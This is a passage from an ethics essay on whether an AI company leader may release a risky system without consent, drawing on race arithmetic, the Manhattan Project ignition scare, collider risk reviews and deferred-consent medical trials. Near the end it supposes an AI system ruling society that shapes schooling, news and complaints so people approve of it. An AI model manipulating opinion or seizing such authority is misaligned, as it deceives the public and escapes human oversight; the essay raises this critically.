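30% × q + 10% × (1 − q)

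This is higher than the 20% risk of releasing now only if q is more than one half. If the rival's system is no more dangerous than the leader's (20%), an early release can't reduce the risk. To reduce the risk, an early release also has to stop the rival from releasing. If both companies release and the risks are independent, the chance of survival is 56% (0.8 × 0.7), compared with 70% if only the rival does.

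The leader therefore needs good evidence that the rival is close, that its system is much more dangerous, and that his own release would prevent the rival's. The rival's leader may be making the same argument about him, and at most one of them can be right about whose system is safer. Saunders similarly warns against hurrying because of a competitor whose progress you haven't checked. He also recommends that a company write down in advance when it would stop racing, and that it make a serious attempt at negotiation even if it seems unlikely to work.

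A leader may also have helped to create the hurry. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will slow down only when the whole industry does. If every company takes that position, each one creates the urgency that the others cite. A motorist who drives too fast to stop at a crossing should still swerve without consulting anyone, but he can't use the lack of time to excuse his speed. Similarly, a company that built a dangerous system has an even stronger duty than others to halt it. But if the company foresaw years ago that it would have to decide about release, it had time to consult people about that decision.

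When several groups can each act alone, the most optimistic of them tends to decide for all, even if the rest think the action is a mistake. Ord (2022) describes this problem in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* and mentions voting or using the median estimate as a simple remedy. In March 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met in New York to discuss whether to publish evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi wanted to publish but gave way to the other two. A French team published its results anyway, and by the end of April Germany had a secret nuclear project. So restraint by one group may achieve little unless its rivals join in. This is a good reason to seek an agreement with them early, though it doesn't show that Fermi should have published.

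### The bomb and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists were working at Berkeley on ideas for a hydrogen bomb when Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did some calculations and found the idea "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

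The reaction could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and still calculated that the losses were always greater than the gains. But physicists had not measured the relevant reactions before the first atomic test in July 1945, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Teller and his colleagues wrote up their argument in 1946. Measurements in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than they had assumed.

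The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but hardly anyone else knew they had considered the risk. Congress was mostly unaware of the bomb project. The public heard little about the fear of ignition until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about it in a magazine, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. The 1946 report stayed secret until the 1970s.

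Buck's article is also the source of the famous three-in-a-million figure. She reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been higher than that, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) writes that nothing in the surviving analysis could have produced such a figure. Bethe suggested to him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe had earlier written that Buck misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure.

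The number is therefore worthless as an estimate of the danger. It may still show how much danger Compton thought acceptable, since Kent knew of no attempt by him to correct the article. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Many people would have agreed, but he was choosing for everyone, including people already living under the Nazis. The 20% risk in the release case is more than 60,000 times the limit Buck reported.

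Ord credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously, but objects that they checked their work in secret, without outside review, and while their country stood to gain from the bomb. Their later work shows why this matters. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because scientists at Los Alamos had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. Ord suggests that even a secret project could have asked one separate team to repeat the analysis and another to argue against going ahead.

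The main reason for the hurry had been the German bomb project, which was no longer a threat after Germany surrendered two months before the test. The war with Japan continued, but it did not involve a race to build the bomb.

Scientists can also set their own limits in peacetime. Kent describes how physicists who assessed a new particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, first wrote that evidence from the Moon's survival left "a comfortable margin of error". Some of their figures showed only that the risk of destroying the Earth was no greater than about 1 in 10,000. After Kent criticised the remark, they withdrew it and said that separate theoretical arguments were convincing by themselves. But he believed that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no effort to get fresh approval. He wants society to agree on acceptable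 risks long before anyone plans a particular experiment. That would leave much less to guess when time is short.

### Approval after the fact

A leader who can't ask people beforehand may hope that they will approve afterwards. Medical researchers have tested how much such approval is worth. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports 93 interviews with patients and relatives after a trial under the emergency exception to informed consent. Air ambulance crews in the trial had given some badly bleeding patients plasma, the liquid part of blood, and it saved lives.

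| What the interviewer had told people | Approved of their own or their relative's enrolment without consent |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the results | 88% |
| The treatment saved lives | 95% |
| Imagine that it made no difference or did harm | 80% |

Approval rose or fell with the result, even though the researchers' decision to enrol these patients, and what they knew when they made it, were the same in every row. None of the people interviewed had heard about the trial through the public consultation, and almost half didn't remember that they or their relative had been in it. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* found that approval also varied between studies, from 50% to about 96% even among those with favourable results, perhaps because researchers asked the question in different ways.

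Patients who die before they can be asked have no chance to object. Of the 169 patients enrolled at the hospital in Campwala and colleagues' study, 41 had died before the interviews, and relatives of only nine of them took part. Seven people declined because the death was too painful to discuss. Some bereaved relatives do support enrolment without prior consent. In *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, 81% of 32 respondents supported it, and 14 of the 32 had lost the patient. But relatives can give only their own views, which may differ from what the patient would have thought.

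The problem is far worse in the release case, because the system kills either everyone or no one. People can give an opinion afterward only if it killed no one. Survivors with new cures might approve almost unanimously, even if the risk had been 99%. Their approval would therefore show almost nothing about whether the leader had been right to take the risk.

Survivors also adapt to what they have. If a company forces a man to move to another city and he later marries there, he may sincerely be glad of the move, but the company still had no right to force it on him. He judges the move as someone who loves his wife, whom he would otherwise never have met. People who grew up under permanent rule by AI might similarly be glad of it because they have never known anything else.

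An AI system with authority over society could also shape people's later opinions of it. It might choose what children learn, which news people see and which complaints reach anyone else. Even if it never lied, people might approve of it partly because it showed them its successes more often than its failures. A good test is whether they would still approve after learning how their opinion was shaped, but people who rely on the system for information might be unable to find that out.

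Later approval still has some value. People often understand a decision better once they have lived with its results, and the man you hold back from an unsafe bridge may thank you when the interpreter arrives. His thanks are evidence that you understood what he cared about, and they leave him with less to complain about. If most people condemned a decision that had turned out well, that would be strong evidence against it. Many of people's current opinions about democracy or religious freedom also come from their upbringing, which is not enough reason to ignore them.

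Approval given afterwards can also authorise what happens next. When a patient recovers and agrees to stay in an emergency trial, his agreement counts because he could still leave. Similarly, after a leader releases a system, people could authorise its continued use if they were able to withdraw it, but their approval would not give him permission for the risk he had already taken. A leader who halts a dangerous system overnight can ask for approval the following week and switch it back on if people disapprove.
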